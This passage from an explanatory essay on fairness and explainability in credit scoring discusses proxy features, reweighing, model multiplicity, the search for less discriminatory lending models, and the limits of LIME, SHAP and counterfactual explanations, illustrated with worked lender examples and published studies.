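| Default rate with / without it, group A only | 10% / 10% | 30% / 5% |
| Default rate with / without it, group B only | 20% / 20% | 30% / 5% |
| Weight when group is left out | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| Weight when group is included | 0 | 2.10 |
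| Approval-rate ratio if the lender refuses everyone with the feature | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both ratios are far below 0.8, but living in the south predicts default only because it predicts group, whereas late payments predict default equally well within each group. Once the lender knows about late payments, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction.

An analyst can test whether a feature is only standing in for group by fitting the model with and without group and comparing the feature's weights. If the weight disappears when group is included, the feature was only a stand-in, but if the weight stays the same, the feature carries information of its own. Real features often fall in between, and the change then gives a rough idea of how much of the weight was due to group. Boosted models and neural networks have no single weight per feature, so the analyst would instead compare default rates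 or predictions within each group.

Another test checks whether the remaining features can predict the missing attribute, as *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* does for gender. This detects combinations of features that look harmless individually, but it can't tell the two lenders apart, because late payments also help predict a borrower's group. Of the borrowers who paid late, 75% belong to group B.

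Comparing weights requires a record of each borrower's group, which many lenders don't have. Some auditors estimate it from surnames and postcodes, but errors in the estimates can distort the comparison. If the lender with northern and southern borrowers recorded the wrong group for a random 10% of each group, the people recorded as group A would appear to default at 10.3% in the north and 13.1% in the south. Location would seem to predict default within group A, although it doesn't, because a larger share of the people recorded as A would really belong to B in the south than in the north.

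The comparison also does not test the label itself. In the health case, a feature such as past spending could predict future costs well among both Black and White patients but still be a poor indicator of who was ill. An analyst has to check the label separately against another measure of what the organisation cares about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions.

Late payments may be more common in group B because employers pay its members less for the same work. Late payments would still predict default, and a lender that ignored them would make more bad loans, but using them would extend the effects of unfair pay to lending decisions. People who agree on all the statistics, including default rates, can still disagree about whether the lender should use late payments.

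### A test of several models at one lender

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured approval-rate ratios for several kinds of model. The data were 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2%. The lender had no record of ethnicity, so Alcarva estimated a disadvantaged group from applicants' postcodes and the origins of their surnames. He reports that this estimate was not an input to the models:

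| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression after reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees trained to hide group membership | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable formula already had a ratio well below 0.8, so readable weights did not prevent the disparity. The neural network was more accurate and had a lower ratio. Alcarva blames the disparities on proxies such as income and online behaviour. A flexible model can combine weak proxies more effectively, but it can also find more real differences in risk, and the ratios alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

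Reweighing makes some past borrowers count more than others during training, so that the weighted default rate is the same in every group. For the lender with northern and southern borrowers, each defaulter would count as 1.5 people in group A and 0.75 in group B, while each repayer would count as 0.94 in group A and 1.06 in group B. The weighted default rate would then be 15% in both north and south, so location would no longer affect the score. For the lender that uses late payments, reweighing would only change the default rates of 30% and 5% to about 28% and 6%. With a 20% threshold, that lender would still refuse the same people, and its approval ratio would stay at 0.50.

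Reweighing therefore removes a pure proxy but leaves an informative feature mostly intact. If Alcarva's figures are right, a rise from 0.67 to 0.85 with a loss of only 0.011 in AUC would suggest that much of the original gap came from features that carried little information of their own.

But several of the figures are hard to reconcile. Alcarva reports that logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than other applicants. With a ratio of 0.67 between the two approval rates, this implies rates of about 12% and 17%. Since about 85% of applicants repaid, a model that approved so few could classify at most a third of all applicants correctly, yet he gives its accuracy as 78.5%. He also reports a weight of 0.36 on the group indicator that he says the models did not use. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and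 outcome, is 0.162, where lower is better. Predicting a 15.2% chance of default for every applicant would score 0.129.

These figures come from the July 2026 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed. The journal *Risks* has since published a reviewed version. Even if the journal corrected the numbers, they would still describe one lender, whose data are not public, and a group that Alcarva could only estimate. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular ratio, but the arithmetic of north and south is enough to show that deleting a sensitive column doesn't remove its influence.

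Alcarva concludes that lenders can reduce disparities with little downside. Meursault and colleagues are more cautious in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They found that setting separate thresholds for lower-income areas and other areas reduces the disparity in credit scoring but classes more defaulters as good risks, which can hurt borrowers as well as lenders. The trade-off improved when they combined fairness constraints with more sophisticated models. A small fall in AUC doesn't reveal the increase in misclassified defaulters, which depends on where the lender sets its thresholds.

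## Why equally accurate models can use different rules

Reweighing made the approval rates of Alcarva's logistic regression much more equal while barely lowering its AUC. Lenders often have this much freedom to choose among rules even when they aren't trying to reduce a disparity, because many different rules can fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a death but tell very different stories about it.

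Leo Breiman's simplest example is a regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He sketched three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third. Which variables seem to matter therefore depends on which equation is used.

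Breiman found the same with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give him a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all with about equal test error. As Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains, analysts therefore can't tell from the fit alone which model describes how the data came about. (Some of the equally good models may also be simple enough to read.)

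### How many decisions depend on the choice

Two models with different weights may still make the same decisions, so an applicant's concern is how often the models disagree. When they give different yes-or-no answers about someone, one of them must be wrong, so the number of people they disagree about can't exceed their combined number of mistakes. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can therefore disagree about at most 20%, which happens if they never make a mistake about the same person.

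With a threshold of 20%, the invented lender's model made seven mistakes among the 30 test borrowers, refusing five who repaid and accepting two who defaulted. If a second model made the same number of each kind of mistake, but about different people, the two models would disagree about 14 of the 30. Each would refuse nine people and earn the lender £1,100, but the second would accept seven of the nine whom the first refuses. This is the worst case, because the two models share no mistakes. Models trained on the same records usually share many.

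*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how much similarly accurate models disagree. Both compare the most accurate model with all models of the same type whose error is at most slightly higher, for example by one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of people whose outcome would change under at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of outcomes that would change if the organisation switched to any one of them.

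In one of the paper's examples, two yes-or-no features divide 100 people into four groups of 25, and the outcome depends on whether the two features match. No linear model can get all four groups right, but four different linear models each get three right. Any two of these models make different predictions for 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every person would get the opposite prediction from some equally accurate model.

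Marx and colleagues then measured both on eight US datasets about people accused or convicted of crimes, mostly predicting whether they would be arrested again. When models were allowed one percentage point more error than the best model, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset, from an investigation of the COMPAS risk score, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The model that changed the predictions for those 17% corrected the best model's mistakes for about 8% of people and made new mistakes for about 9%, so its overall error hardly changed.

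These figures don't carry over directly to lending. The best models in the study were wrong about 31% to 38% of people, which leaves far more room for disagreement than a 10% error rate would. But organisations can underestimate ambiguity if they don't search thoroughly. When the team trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, as an analyst might, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in a dataset where the true figure, from an exhaustive search, was 44%.

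The choice of model can also matter more to some groups than to others. In a COMPAS dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for White people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a study of risk scores, reports a different order for rearrest: 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for White people and 39% for African Americans. Its results vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models count as near-equal. An organisation would have to measure ambiguity for its own model and data.

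*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports the Rashomon ratio, the share of candidate models that perform nearly as well as the best, for nine public credit datasets. The ratio ranged from 0.45 to 1. It was 1 for four datasets, including the three largest (30,000 to about 250,000 records), so more data did not obviously narrow the choice of model. But the ratio depends on which candidates the researchers included, and it doesn't measure how many borrowers would get a different decision.

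### Equal in testing, different in use

Models that agree about most people in the test data can still behave differently later. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Only some of these models learn a misleading pattern, and the usual test can't show which ones. In the asthma problem, by contrast, any model trained purely for accuracy would tend to learn the misleading pattern.

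In one study, researchers used the records of 703,782 US patients to train 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. Hospitals run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other times for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing reflects how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. The researchers then changed the evaluation data by shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. After the changes, the models did worse and their scores were further apart. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

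In another test, the researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate, with scores from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and had little to do with the model's accuracy. A developer could therefore have had a model that relied less on the stereotype and was about as accurate, but would not have found it by choosing the most accurate one.

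None of these experiments involved loans. A lender could run a similar test by training its model several times with different random seeds and comparing the versions on applicants from a new region or a recession year. If the versions score those applicants differently, the scores depend partly on the random seed, because the lender's records fit more than one rule.

### The same decision for different reasons

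If two models both refuse an applicant, what the lender's letter says may still depend on which model the lender used. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets, two of them about credit applications. Four kinds were built from trees (three versions of gradient boosting and a random forest, which averages many separately grown trees), and the fifth was logistic regression. Training each kind on each dataset with three random seeds produced 360 models.

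All five models made the same yes-or-no prediction in about 68% of test cases. For these cases, Thackshanaramana used SHAP to rank the features by how much they contributed to each model's prediction, then compared the rankings between pairs of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom a boosted model and logistic regression both rated high-risk, the main factor was previous convictions in the boosted model and age in logistic regression.

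Some difference is to be expected, because trees can represent interactions and a plain logistic regression can't, but the size of the disagreement is less certain. The models agreed on yes or no, but one could have put the risk at 51% and another at 95%. Logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79.2% against 82.7% for the best boosted model. Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the regression, which may account for part of the gap. With LIME, a different attribution method, the gap between the two average correlations shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. (Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model.)

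Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the model family rather than chance in training, because boosted models trained on the same data with different seeds gave identical rankings. But the boosting software, XGBoost, makes almost no random choices in its default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model. Neural networks do start from random weights, and in 34.4% of comparisons between two of them the correlation was below 0.5. The preprint is good evidence that the stated reasons depend on the choice of model, but it covers only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, and its percentages may not hold for a particular lender.

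### When the choice of model seems arbitrary

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas published "Model Multiplicity: Opportunities, Concerns, and Solutions" in 2022. Their main concern is that accuracy can't justify refusing an applicant if an equally accurate model would have accepted her. A lender can fix the random seed so that she gets the same answer every time, but that doesn't make the refusal any better justified. Two equally good loan officers might also disagree about her, but an officer's habits affect only the applicants he or she sees, while a model's rules affect everyone who applies.

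Marx and colleagues want organisations to report ambiguity just as they report test error, and to let the people affected contest their results. They also suggest considering a favourable decision for anyone on whom the models disagree. If the invented lender refused only the people both its models refuse, it would accept seven more of the 30 than with the first model alone. Five of the seven would repay and two would default, so its earnings would fall from £1,100 to £800.

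Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them and often more accurate. Decisions about some people will still be close, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes a way to find these people using a single ensemble, a group of models that predict together. In a test, 100 separately trained models tended to disagree about the people who received low consistency scores. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that developers of high-risk systems could use such measures to meet a duty under EU law to report how well a system performs for specific individuals.

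### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender with several equally good models can pick the one that harms a disadvantaged group least, and US law gives it a reason to look for that model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes three steps in a legal challenge to a lending policy under the law at that time. The challenger first shows that the policy affects a protected group worse than others. The lender can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The lender may still be liable if another policy would have met that need with less discriminatory effect. Courts have rarely reached the last step.

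*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory model exists in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact, and that companies should therefore have a duty to make a reasonable search for one. Much depends on what counts as equally good. Suppose the invented lender's 30 test borrowers include 15 people from each of two groups:

| | First model | Second model | Accept everyone |
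| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted from group A / group B | 12 / 9 | 11 / 10 | 15 / 15 |
| Approval-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Share of correct decisions | 77% | 77% | 80% |
| Lender's earnings | £1,100 | £1,100 | £0 |

Gillis and colleagues consider an alternative model only if it refuses no more of the people who would repay, and accepts no more of those who would default, than the current model does. This rules out accepting everyone, which would be the best policy judged only by accuracy and approval rates but earns the lender nothing. Their method searches all linear models that meet both conditions for the one with the smallest disparity. Because the search is exhaustive, it can also prove that no linear model does better on the same data, though a boosted model might.

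They reject the alternative of picking a model at random from a collection each time someone applies. This might reduce the disparity on average, but a refused applicant could get a loan just by applying again.

The second model in the table has a higher ratio only because it accepts one fewer person from group A and one more from group B, so its advantage could disappear among new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, use an extreme case to show how little such measurements of accuracy and disparity can prove. Nobody would use a rule that accepts exactly those past borrowers who repaid and every applicant since, but it has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new.

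Developers normally guard against this with data they have set aside, but when a court compares two models, there may be no unused data left. Applicants' outcomes can take years to appear, and the lender never learns what would have happened with the people it refused. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory model and that courts also need to ask whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, partly by comparing its complexity with the original's.

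They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general. Lenders can still look for a less discriminatory model without finding the best one, so this difficulty doesn't fully excuse them from searching. In their tests, randomly generating other models of the same type sometimes produced one with less disparity on new data, without leaving the lender worse off.

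*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists some of the standards lenders have used for how well an alternative model must perform: within one or two percentage points of the current model, within its margin of error, or better than an earlier version of the system. Which models qualify can vary greatly with the standard. With only 30 test borrowers, the margin of error around 77% accuracy is about 15 points either way, so a much worse model would qualify. With 10,000, it would be under one point. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, reports that US financial institutions share a minimum of anti-discrimination practices largely absent in other fields, but differ in the details of their testing and their search for alternatives.

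A lender can also search across model families, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) does for mortgages. This gives the lender more models to choose from, but if Thackshanaramana is right, switching from a regression to boosted trees may also change the reasons it gives applicants, even when its decisions about them stay the same.

These searches usually keep the label fixed. Laufer and colleagues set aside challenges to the training data and the label, although they note that a plaintiff could raise them. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the big improvement came from predicting illness instead of cost, and a search limited to models that predict cost would not have found it.

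## Explanations produced after the fact

A lender has to tell refused applicants why it refused them. If its model is a neural network or a sum of 500 trees, nobody can read the reasons directly from the model. The lender can instead run a separate program on the trained model to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. LIME and SHAP are feature-attribution methods, which attribute part of a score to each feature. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision.

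### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). The idea is that a complicated rule may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. LIME needs only to be able to run the model:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record, changing some features at random.
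2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few features to these scores, so that errors on nearby copies count most, and reports the formula's weights.

For an email, the altered copies are the same email with random words deleted. In step 4, the original version uses the lasso to pick the features and then sets their weights by least squares. The formula is fitted to the model's scores, not to what borrowers did, so it describes the model, including any mistakes the model makes.

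Someone has to choose how far LIME's altered copies may differ from the original applicant. Take the invented lender's small decision tree, which gave the applicant with 80% of her limit in use and two late payments a score of 83%. If LIME varies her credit use only between 77% and 83%, every copy stays above the tree's cut at 75%. Copies with one late payment score 28% and copies with two or three score 83%, so LIME gives weight only to late payments. If it varies credit use between 40% and 100%, many copies fall below the cut and score 16% or 2%, so credit use also gets a large weight. Time at the address gets some weight too, because the tree uses it below the cut, even though it played no part in the applicant's own score.

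A second run can also produce a different explanation, because it draws different random copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves several kinds of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A linear formula may also fit poorly even for cases similar to the applicant's, as it does when scores jump from 28% to 83% and then stay level. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

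"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on readable models, logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to judge any product review. On average, LIME identified more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that it works on simple models, but people need it for models whose reasoning they can't inspect directly.

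### SHAP

SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, it starts from the model's average score, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expected score. The change can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

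Suppose a lender has a boosted model with two features, late payments and credit use. An applicant's expected score is the average, 10%, when neither is known. It is 25% if only her late payments are known, 15% if only her high credit use is known, and 40% if both are known.

| Order | Late payments add | Credit use adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments first | 25 − 10 = 15 points | 40 − 25 = 15 points |
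| Credit use first | 40 − 15 = 25 points | 15 − 10 = 5 points |
| Average | 20 points | 10 points |

Late payments get 20 points and credit use 10, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 40%. With M features, the share of feature i is

φi = sum over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, the exact calculation requires more than a million values of v, so in practice programs estimate each feature's share from samples or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

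Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing feature must get nothing, and if a model changes so that a feature moves the score at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's share must not fall. LIME's usual settings don't meet all three. But the proof shows only that 20 and 10 is the right split given these conditions, and an applicant may need information that no split provides.

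### What the split leaves out

Late payments alone add 15 points and credit use alone adds 5. The other 10 points appear only when someone has both, and SHAP divides them equally. Two quite different models would produce the same explanation:

| Expected score | Model above | Second model | Third model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing known | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only late payments known | 25% | 30% | 40% |
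| Only credit use known | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Both known | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| SHAP share, late payments | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| SHAP share, credit use | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

An applicant who reads that credit use added 10 points will probably assume that using less credit would help. If we replaced her credit use with other borrowers', her score would fall by 15 points on average in the first model and by 10 in the second. It would not fall in the third, because her late payments alone bring it to 40%. Some extensions of SHAP report interactions separately, but a model with many features has too many pairs for an applicant to read.

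There is also more than one way to treat a feature as unknown. A formula might use the share of the credit limit in use but ignore the card balance, which is almost perfectly correlated with it. One version of SHAP averages over people who match the applicant on the known features. The applicant's balance then nearly determines her share of the limit, so the balance gets about half the credit for the score although the formula never uses it. The other version draws the unknown features from all borrowers, as if features were independent. The balance then correctly gets no credit, but this version requires scores for people who could not exist, such as someone who uses 95% of a £5,000 limit and owes £50. A complex model was not trained on such people, so its scores for them may be meaningless. The most widely used SHAP software takes the second approach because it is much easier to compute.

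### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) recommend explanations such as "You were refused because your income was £30,000; at £45,000 you would have got the loan." They want an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argue that she can do all three without knowing how the model works.

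To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered record's score, y′ is the score the person needs, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one, x. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. To compute d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's spread among past cases and adding up the results, which tends to produce answers that change only a few features. They measure spread as the median distance from the median. If more than half of past borrowers have never paid late, this measure is zero for late payments, and the lender needs another one.

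The explanation an applicant receives depends on how distance is measured. The invented lender's logistic regression gave its first applicant a 60% risk, and she needs to get below 20%. Suppose the typical spread is 20 percentage points for credit use and one late payment for payment history. For time at the address, it could be 24 months, or 60 if the lender's past borrowers vary more in how often they move.

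| Change that would get her the loan | Distance if address spread is 24 months | Distance if it is 60 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No late payments, 60% of limit in use | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One late payment, 25% of limit in use | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| No late payments, 49 months at address | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 189 months at address | 7.5 | 3.0 |

For the same model and the same applicant, the lender would tell her about late payments and credit use if the spread were 24 months, but about late payments and her address if it were 60 months.

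A poor distance measure can give absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, then looked for changes that would bring each of five students to an average prediction. When they did not adjust for the different scales of the features, the results included an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, although the students' real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. After rescaling, the results changed only the exam scores, except that for both Black students they also changed race to white.

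That answer is useful evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual without race isn't evidence that the network ignored it, because a counterfactual describes only some of the ways a decision depends on the inputs. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model, no counterfactual can include it, only a proxy such as the applicant's postcode.

### Whether the person can make the change

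In 2020 Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the assumptions behind counterfactuals and similar explanations that pick out a few features. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant can't undo two late payments. She can only wait until they are more than two years old, and by then her other features will have changed too. If she doesn't move, she will have been at her address for 34 months, and using 72% of her limit will be enough. The 60% given in her letter was too strict because it came from changing each feature separately. Advice to earn more could instead be too lenient, because a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment, which the model may also use.

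Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that a causal model of how the features affect one another would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. They also recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, so that someone who cannot change one feature may be able to change another.

Another assumption is that past data can put features on a common scale of difficulty. In the table, one late payment counts the same as 20 percentage points of credit use, because that is how past borrowers vary. But clearing 20 points of card debt may be easy for someone with savings and impossible for someone without them. Changing a feature can also have effects outside the lending decision. An applicant might be able to pay off her card by selling her car, but she may need the car to get to work.

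The advice is also reliable only if the model stays the same and further changes in the same direction keep improving the applicant's chances. By the time she has paid down her debt, the lender may have refitted its model or raised its threshold. A tree-based model might also accept people who use 60% of their credit limit but refuse those who use 5%, perhaps because few past borrowers used so little. An applicant who paid down more than the amount given in the letter could then be refused again.

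### Methods that disagree about one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

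The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four kinds of model trained on two tables of data. One table covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and the other covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for some people. Disagreement was generally greater in the credit data, possibly because there were more features to rank. Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or greater than that for logistic regression.

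Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The invented lender's three-weight formula is simple enough to show this for three of the six methods. Suppose its average past borrower uses 45% of the limit, has 0.6 late payments and has spent 40 months at the same address. These are the explanations for the first applicant's score, in log-odds:

| Method | Credit use | Late payments | Months at address |
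| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each feature) | 2.0 | 0.7 | −0.01 |
| Gradient multiplied by her value | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

The main reason for her refusal is credit use in the first two rows and late payments in the third. Her ten months at her address count slightly in her favour in the second row, which compares her with an imaginary person who has zero for every feature, including months at an address. They count against her in the third row, where SHAP compares her with the average borrower, who has 40 months. Each row is a correct answer to a different question, and the lender has to decide which question the applicant is asking.

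Few practitioners seem to approach it this way. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. When methods disagreed, participants chose the tested version of SHAP 66.7% of the time.

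*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model partly to make different explanation methods agree. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still omit the same thing, such as an interaction between variables.

### What an explanation rules out

Better methods might solve some of these problems, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the difficulty is mathematical and will remain. The paper examines how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond the score itself.

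Suppose an auditor knows only that a model is some decision tree. Learning an applicant's score rules out every tree that would score her differently, and learning the explanation also rules out every tree that would explain her score differently. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if it makes the group of remaining trees less flexible. To measure flexibility, they draw n random people, label each by coin toss, find the tree in the group that best fits those labels, and average the quality of the fit over many draws. If the explanation leaves this measure, called the Rademacher complexity, unchanged, the model could still treat other people in almost any way.

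SHAP fails this test for trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each of the n people in a separate tiny end group and be adjusted elsewhere to keep the applicant's SHAP shares the same. Gradients fail for the class of all smooth functions, because a smooth function's slope at one point doesn't determine its values a short distance away. An ordinary counterfactual also fails, because it identifies one altered record that would get a different decision but doesn't show what decisions the records in between would get.

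The same paper gives conditions under which explanations are informative. SHAP is informative if the auditor knows that the tree has at most a certain depth, and gradients are informative if the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. If a lender proves that a counterfactual is the nearest possible one, the applicant learns that no smaller change would have helped. But practical programs look for a nearby counterfactual and do not guarantee that it is the nearest. A rule such as "everyone with over 75% of the limit in use and two late payments is refused" is informative about any model, however complex, provided the rule has no exceptions.

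One of the paper's own results makes this standard look too demanding. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, with no interactions, SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature contributed compared with the average. Yet SHAP still counts as uninformative if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs anyway, and that nobody can judge a method formally by looking at each explanation in isolation. The reply is convincing for an auditor, and fairly convincing for an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid down her card, because the answer depends on how the model behaves on other inputs.

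The negative results concern arbitrary functions, so they don't strictly apply to a lender's boosted model with a fixed number of shallow trees. But the positive result may not help much. Combining 500 three-level trees into a single tree could make it 1,500 levels deep, and the proof that SHAP is informative about a tree that deep uses at least 2 to the power of 1,500 random people. The paper establishes whether an explanation carries any information, but not how much information a useful explanation would need.

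In "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that for moderately rich classes of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as telling whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the output. They recommend defining the task first and then testing the model directly on many inputs. A lender, for example, would rescore the applicant with lower credit use instead of inferring the effect from her SHAP shares.

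### Watermarks on cats and dogs

An experiment with images gives a more practical reason for doubt. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In one version of the data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it helped to identify dogs. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. A third version had no watermarks.

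The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others. Five popular methods, including a variant of SHAP, did not. They gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average part of the image in every version. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% or 3%.

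The results looked much like those of a simple edge-detecting filter that uses no trained model. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to how much a feature stands out. In a well-known earlier case, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers took this as proof that the method could expose a model's shortcut. The new results suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

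The experiment used one type of image network and default settings, and did not test LIME. The finding probably applies less to tables of lending data. In a linear formula, SHAP assigns a share of zero to any feature whose weight is zero, however unusual the applicant's value is. If the weight is not zero, an unusual value gets a larger share, but in that case the model has used the value.

Clark and colleagues also discuss a problem that does apply to tables. A model may use a feature that has no relationship with the outcome because it helps remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Suppose everyone's card balance rises in December, but people who apply then are as likely to default as anyone else. A good model would adjust for the season, so an explanation might list "applied in December" in the applicant's favour. This would correctly describe the model's arithmetic, but a reader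 could easily conclude that December applicants are safer borrowers.

### Finding errors

The best case for post-hoc explanations is that they help people notice a model's mistakes without needing a complete account of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

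In another of their tests, a classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% right on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. A version trained without many of these words did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69%). Anyone comparing the two on the held-out posts would have picked the wrong one, but most non-experts recruited online picked the better one after seeing explanations. Other recruits used LIME's lists to delete misleading words. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total and produced a much better classifier.

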